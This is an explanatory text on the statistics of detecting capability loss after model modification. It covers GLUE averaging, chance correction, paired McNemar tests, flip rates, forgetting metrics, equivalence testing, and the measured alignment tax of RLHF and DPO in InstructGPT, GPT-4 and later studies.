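GLUE's overall score is a macro-average, the unweighted mean of its nine task scores. When a task has two measures, such as accuracy and F1, Wang and colleagues first average them to get the task's score. They also multiply correlations by 100 so that all the numbers look like percentages.

One simple system in the GLUE paper shows how this works. It represents a sentence by the average of its words, ignoring their order. On MRPC, one of the paraphrase tasks, it has an accuracy of 73.4 and an F1 of 81.5, which average to a task score of 77.5. Its other task scores are 0.0 for CoLA, 80.0 for SST-2, 65.3 for QQP, 60.0 for STS-B, 56.2 for MNLI, 72.1 for QNLI, 54.1 for RTE and 65.1 for WNLI. The average of the nine task scores is 58.9, which is the system's overall GLUE score.

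The system shows no ability on either CoLA or WNLI, but the two tasks add 0 and 7.2 points to its average. Its Matthews correlation on CoLA is zero, while its WNLI score is 65.1 because Wang and colleagues replaced every model's answers on that task with the most common label.

A program that ignored the sentences and gave the same answer to every item in a task would get an overall GLUE score of roughly 40. It would score 0 on CoLA and STS-B, about 50 on the tasks with two equally common labels, and about 75 on MRPC. A GLUE score of 60 is therefore about a third of the way from this baseline to a perfect score.

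This distorts a damage check because the complete loss of an ability lowers the average more on some tasks than on others. A model that falls from 50 to zero on CoLA loses 5.6 points of its GLUE average. A model that loses all its ability to recognise paraphrases and always answers "yes" on MRPC falls from 88 to 75 on that task, which lowers its GLUE average by only 1.4 points.

The same problem arises when researchers average different tests, such as GLUE tasks with two labels and MMLU questions with four options. One remedy is to express each score as a share of the distance between chance and a perfect score:

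corrected score = (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

Corrected for chance, a fall from 80% to 70% on a four-option test becomes a fall from 73% to 60%. With two equally common labels, it becomes a fall from 60% to 40%, because the model has lost a larger share of its above-chance score. If the labels are not equally common, "chance" should be the score from always giving whichever single answer scores best. The correction makes scores easier to compare but not more precise, because it also magnifies random error.

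### Averages across tests

Many papers go a step further and combine several tests into one figure for general ability. Kim and colleagues define the general capability *C* of a model π as its mean score on *K* tests:

*C*(π) = (*c*₁(π) + *c*₂(π) + … + *c*ₖ(π)) / *K*

Here *c*₁ is the score on the first test and *c*ₖ the score on the last. They define forgetting as the difference between the original and the modified model:

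*F* = *C*(original model) − *C*(modified model)

Kim and colleagues use five tests, so each test contributes a fifth of its own fall.

The mean can hide differences between the scores it combines, as it does for one of their models, a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained to be harmless on data chosen by a method called LESS.

| Test | Ability | Original | Modified | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
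| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 68.78 | 67.45 | −1.33 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 80.55 | 74.47 | −6.08 |
| ARC-Challenge | Science questions | 83.62 | 83.62 | 0.00 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 66.46 | 69.51 | +3.05 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 84.91 | 79.15 | −5.76 |
| Mean | | 76.86 | 74.84 | −2.02 |

Forgetting is only 2.02 points, but the model lost about 6 points on both instructions and mathematics, and its gain in programming offsets part of that loss. HumanEval, the programming test, has only 164 problems, so the gain is five more solved problems and could easily be luck. Because each test has equal weight, one HumanEval problem changes the mean as much as about 85 MMLU questions do.

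If the programming gain counted as zero, as in the method that *InstructReplay* uses, forgetting would be 2.6 points. This method is a little better, but it still does not show where the losses are. A model that loses 4 points on each of five tests has the same forgetting as one that loses 20 points in mathematics and nothing elsewhere. With ten tests, the same 20-point loss would lower the mean by only two points and be easier to miss. Adding tests therefore makes a damage check broader but can make its average less sensitive to a large loss on one test. A researcher can still catch such a loss by also reporting the change on each test.

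## How large must a drop be to count as damage?

A modified model rarely gets exactly the same score as the original, even when the modification has done no harm, because some answers change and the gains and losses seldom balance. Before calling a drop damage, a researcher has to show that it is larger than chance would produce. How large a drop chance can produce depends on how many items the test has and how many of them flip from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

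### The error in one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of model testing, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that the test's makers could have asked. Another sample would have given a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. If a model answers a fraction *p* of *n* items correctly, it is

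standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a model that scores 80% on the 500 test items of OpenBookQA, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. In about 95% of samples, an interval calculated this way would contain the model's score on the full set of possible questions.

| Test | Items | Score | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
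|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA, test set | 500 | 80% | 1.8 | 76.5% to 83.5% |
| RTE, development set | 277 | 70% | 2.8 | 64.6% to 75.4% |
| One small MMLU subject | 100 | 70% | 4.6 | 61.0% to 79.0% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 14,042 | 70% | 0.4 | 69.2% to 70.8% |

The formula assumes that the items are independent, but RACE questions on the same passage are not. Miller's version for grouped questions adds a term for how strongly the results within a group are correlated. On the high-school part of RACE, it raised the standard error for Anthropic's models from 0.46 to 0.51 points. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the standard error tripled.

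Written answers add another source of error when the model chooses its words partly at random, because it can then give different answers to the same question. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the results. For tests answered with a single letter, he suggests replacing each item's score of 1 or 0 with the probability the model gives to the correct letter. This removes the randomness and also shows a loss of certainty even when accuracy stays the same.

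### Comparing the models item by item

The standard error of a single score is a poor estimate of the error in the difference between two models' scores. Both models answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so much of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Suppose the original model scores 80% on OpenBookQA and the modified model 78%. Taking the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors gives a standard error of 2.6 points for the difference, which is too large because that formula assumes the models answered different questions.

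A paired comparison takes advantage of this by looking at each item separately. Let *b* be the number of items that go from right to wrong and *c* the number that go from wrong to right. Then, on *N* items,

drop = (*b* − *c*) / *N*

standard error of the drop ≈ √(*b* + *c*) / *N*

Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, do not affect the drop. If 25 of the 500 items go from right to wrong and 15 go from wrong to right, the drop is 2 points and its standard error is about 1.3 points, half the figure from the unpaired calculation. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, estimate that ignoring the pairing overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2 for a typical compressed model, so researchers who ignore it will miss real losses.

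McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses the same two counts to judge whether luck could explain the drop:

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

Here the test statistic is 10² / 40, or 2.5, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11. This means that if losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 would occur about 11% of the time. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this drop does not qualify.

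The test has several versions. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a common correction for small counts, which subtracts 1 from the difference between *b* and *c* before squaring it. This correction would raise the p-value here to 0.15. Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact, one-sided version because a researcher looking for damage cares only about losses. Its p-value here is the chance of getting at least 25 heads in 40 tosses of a fair coin, which is 7.7%. The 2-point drop isn't significant in any of these versions.

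With the same flip rates on 14,000 items, 700 answers would change from right to wrong and 420 from wrong to right. The drop would still be 2 points, but χ² would be 70, and a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a quadrillion tests. At these flip rates, a 2-point drop becomes significant in the simple version of the test at about 770 items.

A small benchmark can still give a significant result if nearly all the flips go in the same direction. In a 20-item example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method fixes eight errors and introduces one, for an exact two-sided p-value of 0.04. The gain of five HumanEval problems in Kim and colleagues' comparison could not be significant by the same test, because even five gains and no losses would give a p-value of 0.06.

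The flip rate also determines the smallest real loss a researcher can expect to detect. If 8% of items flip, the researcher has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 3.5 points on OpenBookQA, 4.8 points on RTE's development set or 0.7 points on MMLU. In Miller's example of planning a new test, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference requires about 1,000 questions.

Since only flips carry information, Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping items that are unlikely to flip. They ran Llama-3.1-8B ten times on MMLU-Pro with a little randomness and found that its result never changed on 5,604 of the 12,032 questions. Removing these questions shortened the test by almost half but kept more than 85% of the flips that two compressed versions of the model produced. Repeated damage checks would therefore take less compute. However, a more drastic modification might damage answers that are stable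 under slight randomness, and a shortened test would miss this.

A paired test requires the result for every item, which papers often don't publish. Researchers who run the benchmarks themselves can get these results from the EleutherAI harness. Kübler and colleagues provide a script that applies their statistical tests to the harness's output, and the software library *evalci* (2026) adds confidence intervals and corrections for grouped questions.

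### When the score stays the same but the answers change

Answers that flip from wrong to right offset those that flip from right to wrong, so two models can have the same score while answering many questions differently. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) reports this in compressed models. Most of the models were quantized, meaning that their numbers were stored less precisely to save memory. Across six quantization methods and seven tests, including MMLU, accuracy changed by no more than 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. When the researchers removed a model's last layers one by one, MMLU accuracy hardly changed at first, while flips increased steadily.

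Dutta and colleagues explain that losses and gains are close because a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily than correct ones, even though a correct answer can turn into any of three wrong ones and a wrong answer must change to the one correct option to count as a gain. They attribute this to the gap between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices, which is smaller when the model is wrong. On MMLU, the gap for the chat version of Llama-2-70B averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of this model's correct answers and 13.2% of its incorrect ones.

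Suppose a model with these rates starts at 60%. It loses 3.0 points on items it used to answer correctly. Another 5.3% of the items change from a wrong answer to a different one, and if a third of the new answers are correct, the model gains 1.8 points. Its score falls by only 1.2 points, although 4.8% of the items have flipped between right and wrong. In practice more than a third of the new answers are correct, so the gains come closer to the losses.

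Dutta and colleagues argue that these hidden changes matter to users. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades a model's replies in 80 two-turn conversations, compressed models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals. So a multiple-choice score can stay nearly constant while the model's writing gets worse.

However, a high flip rate does not prove damage. Kübler and colleagues ran the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B a second time with the same command, and 1.3% of the items flipped. Using other software or hardware raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. Computers round numbers slightly differently when they perform the same calculation in a different order, which can change the model's answer when two options are nearly tied. Two compressed versions of the model had nearly the same flip rate, 8.7% and 9.0%, but the first lost no accuracy and the second lost 0.8 points, a highly significant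 drop.

The flip rate measures how many of a model's answers have changed, but not whether they have become worse. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026), a study of compressed models, therefore counts gains and losses separately. Separate counts are even more important after safety training, which is supposed to change the model. A compressed model should imitate the original as closely as possible, so any flip is a kind of failure. Training a model to be honest, however, may rightly change some of its answers, though probably not many of those about chemistry.

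Flips often cancel out in published results. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), a single-author preprint, compared compressed models with their originals on 1,707 combinations of model and test. The typical flip rate was about five times the typical change in accuracy. In 145 of the comparisons, the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right.

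### Measuring what a model has forgotten

Jackson Harmon and colleagues at the Tübingen AI Center studied flips after post-training rather than after compression. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, they argue that averages measure lost knowledge poorly because learning one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another. They sort every item into one of four outcomes.

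| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before training** | Retention | Forgetting |
| **Wrong before training** | Backward transfer | Non-acquisition |

Forgetting, *F*, is the share of all items that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer, *BT*, is the share that go from wrong to right. The drop in accuracy is *F* − *BT*.

Some of these flips are the result of guessing. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer to an item or guesses evenly among the *k* options. Since a guess is wrong *k* − 1 times for every time it is right, a model with accuracy *a* has a share of lucky guesses equal to (1 − *a*) / (*k* − 1). They multiply the original model's lucky guesses by the modified model's error rate to estimate how much forgetting comes from luck:

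*F* from chance = (1 − *a* before) / (*k* − 1) × (1 − *a* after)

corrected *F* = *F* − *F* from chance, or zero if this is negative

In one example, a model's score on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% because 10% of the items go from right to wrong and none improve. Lucky guesses account for 0.20 / 3, or 6.7%, of the original model's answers. Multiplying this by 0.30, the modified model's error rate, gives 2%, so corrected forgetting is 10% minus 2%, or 8%. Both the first version of the paper, from October 2025, and the version published at a 2026 conference give "about 6%" for this example, which does not follow from the paper's formula.

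The correction for backward transfer is the same size for both quantities, so subtracting it from each leaves the difference between them unchanged, unless one would become negative.

These assumptions are simplifications. Models can often rule out some options or prefer certain letters, so they don't guess evenly. Harmon and colleagues also assume that a model's guesses before and after training are independent, but a model may make the same wrong guess both times, which produces fewer chance flips. If the model does guess afresh, though, their formula probably corrects too little. When the original model had to guess an item, the modified model will likely have to guess it too, and will then be wrong 75% of the time, not 30%. In the example, luck would then account for 5 points of forgetting instead of 2.

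Running the original model twice avoids these assumptions, because any flips between the two runs must come from chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which looks for changes in how models tend to behave, includes a test of this kind. Harmon and colleagues advise repeating their measurements because their models generated their reasoning with some randomness.

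### Forgetting at different stages of training

Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 models with the versions they were trained from. They used 12 public tests, including MMLU, which they divided into about 100 parts and sorted into nine groups, such as mathematics and liberal arts. They call corrected forgetting low if it is below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%.

| Type of training | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
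|---|---|---|
| Further training on large collections of code or mathematics | Low to moderate | Low |
| Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests | Low to moderate | Moderate, especially in mathematics |
| Reasoning training of a model without instruction tuning | Low to moderate | Moderate to high, especially in mathematics and logic |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | Low | Low, apart from large gains on written mathematics |
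| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | Varies | Varies |

Larger models generally forgot less. The team also tried to undo forgetting by averaging a model's weights from before and after training, but this did not help reliably, and in two of the three cases it made the model worse.

These results are milder than many earlier studies of forgetting would suggest, but they are not negligible, because "low" forgetting can mean up to 10% of the items. Comparing scores before and after can also miss forgetting of this size. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, the difference in scores showed little forgetting, but counting the forgotten items showed a moderate amount.

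Forgetting was highest in the culture and knowledge groups, both after instruction tuning and after reasoning training of models that had not been instruction-tuned. But the culture group has only two tasks, about film recommendations and sports, so it is weak evidence about culture in general.

Much of the measured forgetting may also be a problem of format. Models trained on code sometimes put their answers inside a program, where the grading software had trouble finding them. Others gave a number when the prompt asked for the letter of an option. When Harmon and colleagues gave untuned models the prompt meant for chat models, forgetting after training on code appeared large, but it was much smaller when they included solved examples. Format may also explain some of the gains, because instruction tuning makes it easier to draw out knowledge the model already had. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge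 that their measure captures failures to produce an answer as well as lost knowledge.

### Showing that a model has not become worse

The lack of a significant difference does not show that a modification did no damage, though researchers often conclude that it does. For the 2-point drop on 500 items, the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.5 points to a loss of 4.5, so the result is compatible with no damage but also with a loss of 4 points. A smaller test would make a significant result even less likely, so a researcher who wanted to find no damage could use fewer questions.

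An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher sets a tolerance, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and assumes that the real difference is at least this large until the data show otherwise. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, called two one-sided tests. One test rules out a loss as large as the tolerance, and the other rules out a gain that large. The researcher can run both by checking that a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the tolerance. A damage check needs only the test for losses, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test.

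With a tolerance of 3 points, the two versions of the worked case give different results:

- On 500 items, the 90% interval runs from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 4.1. The researcher can't show that there is damage, or that any damage is below 3 points.
- On 14,000 items, it runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a loss of 2.4. The modified model is worse, but by less than the tolerance.

*NOLLI* (2026) compared how well models solve puzzles in Korean and English. McNemar's test found statistically significant differences for four models, but the largest was 4.8 points, well within the study's tolerance of 10.

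The tolerance must be set before the result is known, because anyone who sets it afterwards can make it wide enough to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates its margins from the data, so it claims only to have ruled out effects larger than those margins, not to have shown equivalence. The translation study set its tolerance at 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. Damage checks have no agreed tolerance. A reasonable choice would depend on how the model will be used and how far its score is above chance.

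Singh gives a formula for the number of items needed to pass such a test:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × flip rate / tolerance²

The first number limits the risk of wrongly passing a damaged model to 5%. The second gives an undamaged model an 80% chance of passing. Compressed models typically flipped 14% of the MMLU items in Singh's data, so a tolerance of 2 points requires 2,164 items and a tolerance of 1 point requires 8,656. With OpenBookQA's 500 items and the same flip rate, the smallest workable tolerance is about 4 points. The formula fits a one-sided test for losses, although Singh presents it as one for two-sided equivalence. A two-sided test with the same reliability would need about 3,000 items for a tolerance of 2 points. These item counts assume that the models are equally good, and a model with a small real loss would need more items to pass.

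So far, few researchers state in advance how large a drop they will accept. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found none with a tolerance stated in advance. The sample is small and does not cover safety training.

### Testing many subjects at once

A researcher who tests each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately has to allow for false alarms. If the model is undamaged, a one-sided test for losses at the 5% level has up to a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 57 tests produce about three on average. If the subjects were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 95%. A researcher who reported only the worst subject would therefore nearly always seem to have found damage.

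The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each subject then needs a p-value below 0.0009. This is very strict for the subjects with only 100 questions. If eight answers go from right to wrong and none improve, accuracy falls by 8 points, but the exact one-sided p-value is 0.004, which is still too high. Even with no gains, it would take at least 11 losses to meet the threshold. Holm's method, which *NOLLI* uses, is somewhat less strict because it relaxes the threshold after each significant result.

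Combining results across subjects or benchmarks can be more sensitive than examining them one by one. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to do this. The pooled test adds up all the losses and gains as if they came from one large benchmark, and works best when damage is widespread. The max-drop test takes the subject with the strongest evidence of a loss and simulates how often chance alone would produce evidence that strong in at least one subject. It works best when only one subject is affected. Fisher's method combines the separate p-values and is a compromise between the other two tests.

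Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of these methods gives a p-value below 0.05, which can push the false-alarm rate as high as 15%. They say in their abstract that their method can confidently attribute drops as small as 0.3 points to real damage, but the p-value for that drop was 0.025 in the pooled test. They tested 13 compressed models, and if none had been damaged, there would still have been about a one in four chance of at least one p-value that low. The evidence for the larger drops is much stronger.

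A researcher who already suspects a particular kind of damage can avoid most of this problem by choosing a few subjects before running the test. For example, MMLU's mathematical subjects can be combined into a single comparison, which needs no correction and has far more than 100 questions. An unexpected drop in some other subject would then be a reason to test that subject again with new questions.

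## What have these tests shown about training on human preferences?

Preference training has usually lowered language models' scores only slightly on tests where they pick an option or a label, and more on tests where they have to write the answer. Results conflict on whether scores drop less for large models than for small ones. Preference training can also raise a score without teaching the model anything new, which can hide a loss of ability.

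### The first measurements

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) described the alignment tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* as a general concern that aligned models may be weaker than unaligned ones. They measured it for two methods much milder than RLHF. One was a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. The other, context distillation, trained a model to behave as if that prompt were present.

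On two programming tests, small models did much worse with the prompt, while the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did better. On Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, models of all sizes lost a little accuracy with both methods. Reformatting the Lambada questions changed the scores far more than the prompt did. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger methods might still reduce performance.

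### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues found a clear drawback to using RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They first trained GPT-3 on answers contractors wrote, then used the contractors' rankings of the model's own answers for RLHF. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

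RLHF alone lowered scores on several public tests. To reduce this decline, the team combined each reinforcement learning update with one that made text from GPT-3's original training data more probable. The table shows few-shot results for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters. SQuAD and DROP use F1, translation uses BLEU (a measure of overlap with a reference translation), and the others use accuracy.

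| Test | What the model does | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF plus original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Writes an answer from a passage | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | Writes an answer that may need counting or arithmetic | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | Writes a translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| WSC | Writes the noun a pronoun refers to | 79.8 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| HellaSwag | Chooses how a paragraph continues | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
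| RTE | Judges entailment | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| SST | Judges whether a film review is positive | 94.4 | 94.4 | 93.8 |

RLHF alone lowered all four scores for written answers by more than 7 points. On the GLUE tasks RTE and SST, it raised one score and left the other unchanged, so a researcher who had run only those two would have missed these drops.

Adding the original text recovered most of the losses. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy on their smallest model, which was to penalize it more heavily for moving away from the original model's behaviour. Even at 100 times its usual strength, the penalty did not fully restore the SQuAD and DROP scores, and it greatly reduced what the model learned from the reward.

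The InstructGPT paper's abstract calls the remaining regressions minimal, which fits the few-shot scores better than the zero-shot ones. On zero-shot DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5 and the final InstructGPT only 15.2. Adding solved examples to the prompt cut this gap from 12.3 points to 1.9, so much of it probably came from how the model worded its answers. DROP's F1 score measures word overlap with a short reference answer such as "25 to 44", so a correct answer in a full sentence loses points. A model trained only on the contractors' written answers scored 15.8, which suggests most of the zero-shot loss came from learning to answer like an assistant and not from the rankings.

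### Larger models and exams

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that small models scored lower on a wide variety of tests after RLHF. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher on zero-shot tests and about the same on few-shot tests. The paper calls such gains alignment bonuses. RLHF also made models that had already trained on code better at programming, presumably because they became better at following instructions.

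The InstructGPT results do not show the same advantage for large models. With RLHF alone, few-shot SQuAD scores fell by 10.8 points for the model with 1.3 billion parameters, 10.0 for the one with 6 billion and 17.8 for the one with 175 billion. The largest model also lost the most on translation and DROP.

A year later, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, and the report concludes that the training did not substantially alter the model's capability. Scores on individual exams changed much more. The score on a chemistry olympiad exam rose from 51.7% to 63.3%, and the score on the SAT writing section fell from 90.9% to 84.1%.

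Luck could explain many of these changes because some of the exams are short. The SAT writing scores, for example, correspond to 40 and then 37 correct answers out of 44. The stable average is better evidence, but only about multiple-choice questions. According to the report, written answers were hard to compare fairly because its method of collecting them probably favoured a model that follows instructions. The comparison therefore left out the kind of test on which InstructGPT had lost the most.

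### Higher scores without new knowledge

A model may be able to do a task but not treat a prompt as a request to do it. Before instruction training, GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so it might follow a question with another question. RLHF trains a model to treat the prompt as a task, which can raise its score even if the training adds no knowledge.

Comparing zero-shot and few-shot scores helps to separate this effect from a real gain, because the solved examples in a few-shot prompt also show the original model what to do. Ouyang and colleagues' results for the 6-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF alone show how much difference the examples can make.

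| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | After RLHF | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Zero-shot | 61.6% | 82.0% | +20.4 |
| SST | Few-shot | 93.0% | 88.0% | −5.0 |
| RTE | Zero-shot | 61.7% | 70.8% | +9.1 |
| RTE | Few-shot | 68.2% | 58.5% | −9.7 |

With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 could already judge 93% of the film reviews correctly. After RLHF, the model did better without examples but worse with them. A damage check that used only zero-shot prompts would have shown a 20-point improvement and no loss. The largest model's few-shot scores on these two tasks held steady or rose, so the pattern is not universal. Researchers comparing a model from before instruction training with its preference-trained version should still use both zero-shot and few-shot prompts.

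A score can also rise because a model becomes more consistent on problems it could already solve some of the time. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) examines reinforcement learning on mathematics, not on preferences. When reinforcement learning followed supervised training, as it usually does, the model solved more problems on a single try but fewer within 32 tries, a pattern researchers call sharpening.

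Suppose a model solves one problem on 40% of its tries and another on 10%. Its average success on a single try is 25%, and with 32 tries it will almost certainly solve both. After training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its single-try average has risen to 45%, but it can now solve only one of the problems. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, without the supervised stage, improved both single-try success and success over many tries, so sharpening is not inevitable.

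### Scores during training, and averaging the weights

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked test scores during preference training. They first taught OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to follow instructions. They then trained it to be helpful and harmless, mainly by rejection sampling. In this method, the model writes several replies to each prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the language model trains on those replies before the cycle repeats.

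Lin and colleagues sorted their tests into three groups:

- Common sense: ARC Easy and ARC Challenge (school science), PIQA (everyday physical situations) and RACE, all scored by accuracy.
- Reading: SQuAD and DROP, scored by F1.
- Translation: French to English, scored by BLEU.

As the reward rose, the reading and translation scores fell throughout. The common-sense score first rose and then fell.

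RACE fits poorly in the common-sense group because its questions are about a passage. The group's average does not show whether RACE fell with the other reading tests or rose at first with the science questions. The grouping also happens to separate multiple-choice tests from tests with written answers, so an apparent difference between common sense and reading may be a difference between choosing an answer and writing one. Scoring RACE separately, once as multiple choice and once with written answers, would help to settle this.

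The early rise in the common-sense score may come from the model using its existing knowledge better, before losses outweigh that gain. If so, a researcher who tested the model only at the start and when the score had returned to its original level would wrongly conclude that nothing had changed. Ouyang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained their smallest model for twice the usual time, with text from its original training mixed in. Its DROP and SQuAD scores began above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

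The remedy that worked best for Lin and colleagues was to average each weight of the model from before and after preference training:

averaged weight = (1 − α) × weight before + α × weight after

Averaging gives the original model when α is 0 and the fully trained one when α is 1. Values in between give models that keep more of the original test scores than the fully trained one but usually earn less reward. Plotting reward against test score for many values of α traces a curve, and a better method's curve has higher test scores at the same reward. Averaging beat nearly all the alternatives, including stopping early and penalising changes to the weights. It also beat mixing in original training text on two of three benchmarks, even with up to four times as much of that text as preference data.

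The effect depended on which layers Lin and colleagues averaged. Averaging only the first third of the layers improved both the reward and the test scores, so they developed a version that chooses a separate α for each third. They applied it to Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO. Its reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9, its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2 and its common-sense score from 66.3 to 66.6. GPT-4, acting as judge, also preferred its replies slightly more often than before. Without scores from before DPO, we can't tell what share of the loss the method recovered.

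Averaging may not work as well elsewhere, since it did not reliably undo forgetting in Harmon and colleagues' tests.

### Choosing the preference data

In August 2026, Kim and colleagues examined whether some preference data cause more forgetting than others. They used DPO to train two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 43,000 pairs of replies, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The table shows how each test score changed when they trained on all the data.

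| Test | Llama, helpful | Llama, harmless | Qwen, helpful | Qwen, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −2.56 | −3.12 | −0.47 | −0.49 |
| ARC-Challenge | −2.05 | −3.76 | 0.00 | −0.77 |
| IFEval (instructions) | −9.87 | −6.43 | −5.99 | −2.84 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | −8.64 | −8.34 | −0.23 | −3.34 |
| HumanEval (programming) | −3.66 | −5.48 | −4.88 | 0.00 |
| Mean | −5.35 | −5.42 | −2.31 | −1.49 |

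Scores on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, the two multiple-choice tests, generally fell less than scores on the three tests with written answers. A researcher who ran only MMLU on the helpful version of Llama would have seen a loss of 2.6 points and missed losses of 9 to 10 points in mathematics and following instructions.

Kim and colleagues scored every preference pair on three features. The first, the reference margin, measures how strongly the original model already favours one of the two replies:

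margin = log *p*(chosen) / tokens in chosen − log *p*(rejected) / tokens in rejected

If the margin is large and positive, the model already prefers the right reply, and training on the pair will teach it little. If it is large and negative, training has to reverse a strong preference, which may take large changes to the weights. The second feature is the difference in length between the replies, because a large one can make DPO respond more to length than quality. The third is how much vocabulary the pair shares with general ability tests.

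To check these features, the team split the data into fifths by each one and trained Llama on each fifth separately. The fifth with the riskiest margins caused 3.48 points of forgetting, compared with 0.08 for the safest, and the model learned less about human preferences from it. Large differences in length also increased forgetting, from 0.38 to 2.19 points. Shared vocabulary had little effect on forgetting, but the model learned less from the pairs that shared the most.

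The resulting method, BALIGN, combines the three scores and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest risk. The next table compares training on these pairs with training on all the data and on a random 5%. Forgetting is the mean loss on the five tests. Gain is the increase, in percentage points, in how often the model assigns a higher probability to the reply people preferred than to the one they rejected.

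| Model and goal | Forgetting: all data | Random 5% | BALIGN | Gain: all data | Random 5% | BALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpful | 5.35 | 2.09 | 0.86 | 3.76 | 3.16 | 4.61 |
| Llama, harmless | 5.42 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 8.67 | 7.00 | 10.82 |
| Qwen, helpful | 2.31 | 1.13 | 0.38 | 3.33 | 1.92 | 3.39 |
| Qwen, harmless | 1.49 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 8.06 | 3.46 | 8.37 |

BALIGN reduced forgetting by between 1.4 and 4.5 points compared with training on all the data. Much of this came from using fewer pairs, since training on a random 5% of them achieved between 58% and 97% of the reduction. For the harmless version of Llama, BALIGN improved on random selection by only 0.15 points, about as much as one HumanEval problem adds to the mean. The paper gives no error margins, so this difference could easily be luck. BALIGN's clearer advantage over random selection is that its models learned the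 preferences better.

The gain measures which of two existing replies the model assigns a higher probability, not the quality of what it writes. It also compares the total probability of each reply, which tends to favour shorter ones.

### Why the results differ

Model size alone does not explain the differences. Llama and Qwen have almost the same number of parameters, yet when trained on the same data, Llama forgot more than twice as much as Qwen in training for helpfulness and more than three times as much for harmlessness. Something else about the original models must matter, such as their earlier training. Neither is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models depend heavily on written working, so their losses could be different.

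The amount and type of training data affect how much a model forgets. Adding text from its original training restored much of what InstructGPT had lost, and cutting the preference data to 5% greatly reduced forgetting in Llama and Qwen.

The studies also started from different kinds of model. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a model that had not been trained to follow instructions, so their results include both the gains and the losses from that training. Lin and colleagues started from models that already followed instructions, as did Kim and colleagues. Those models had less to gain from recognising a prompt as a task, so any loss is easier to see.

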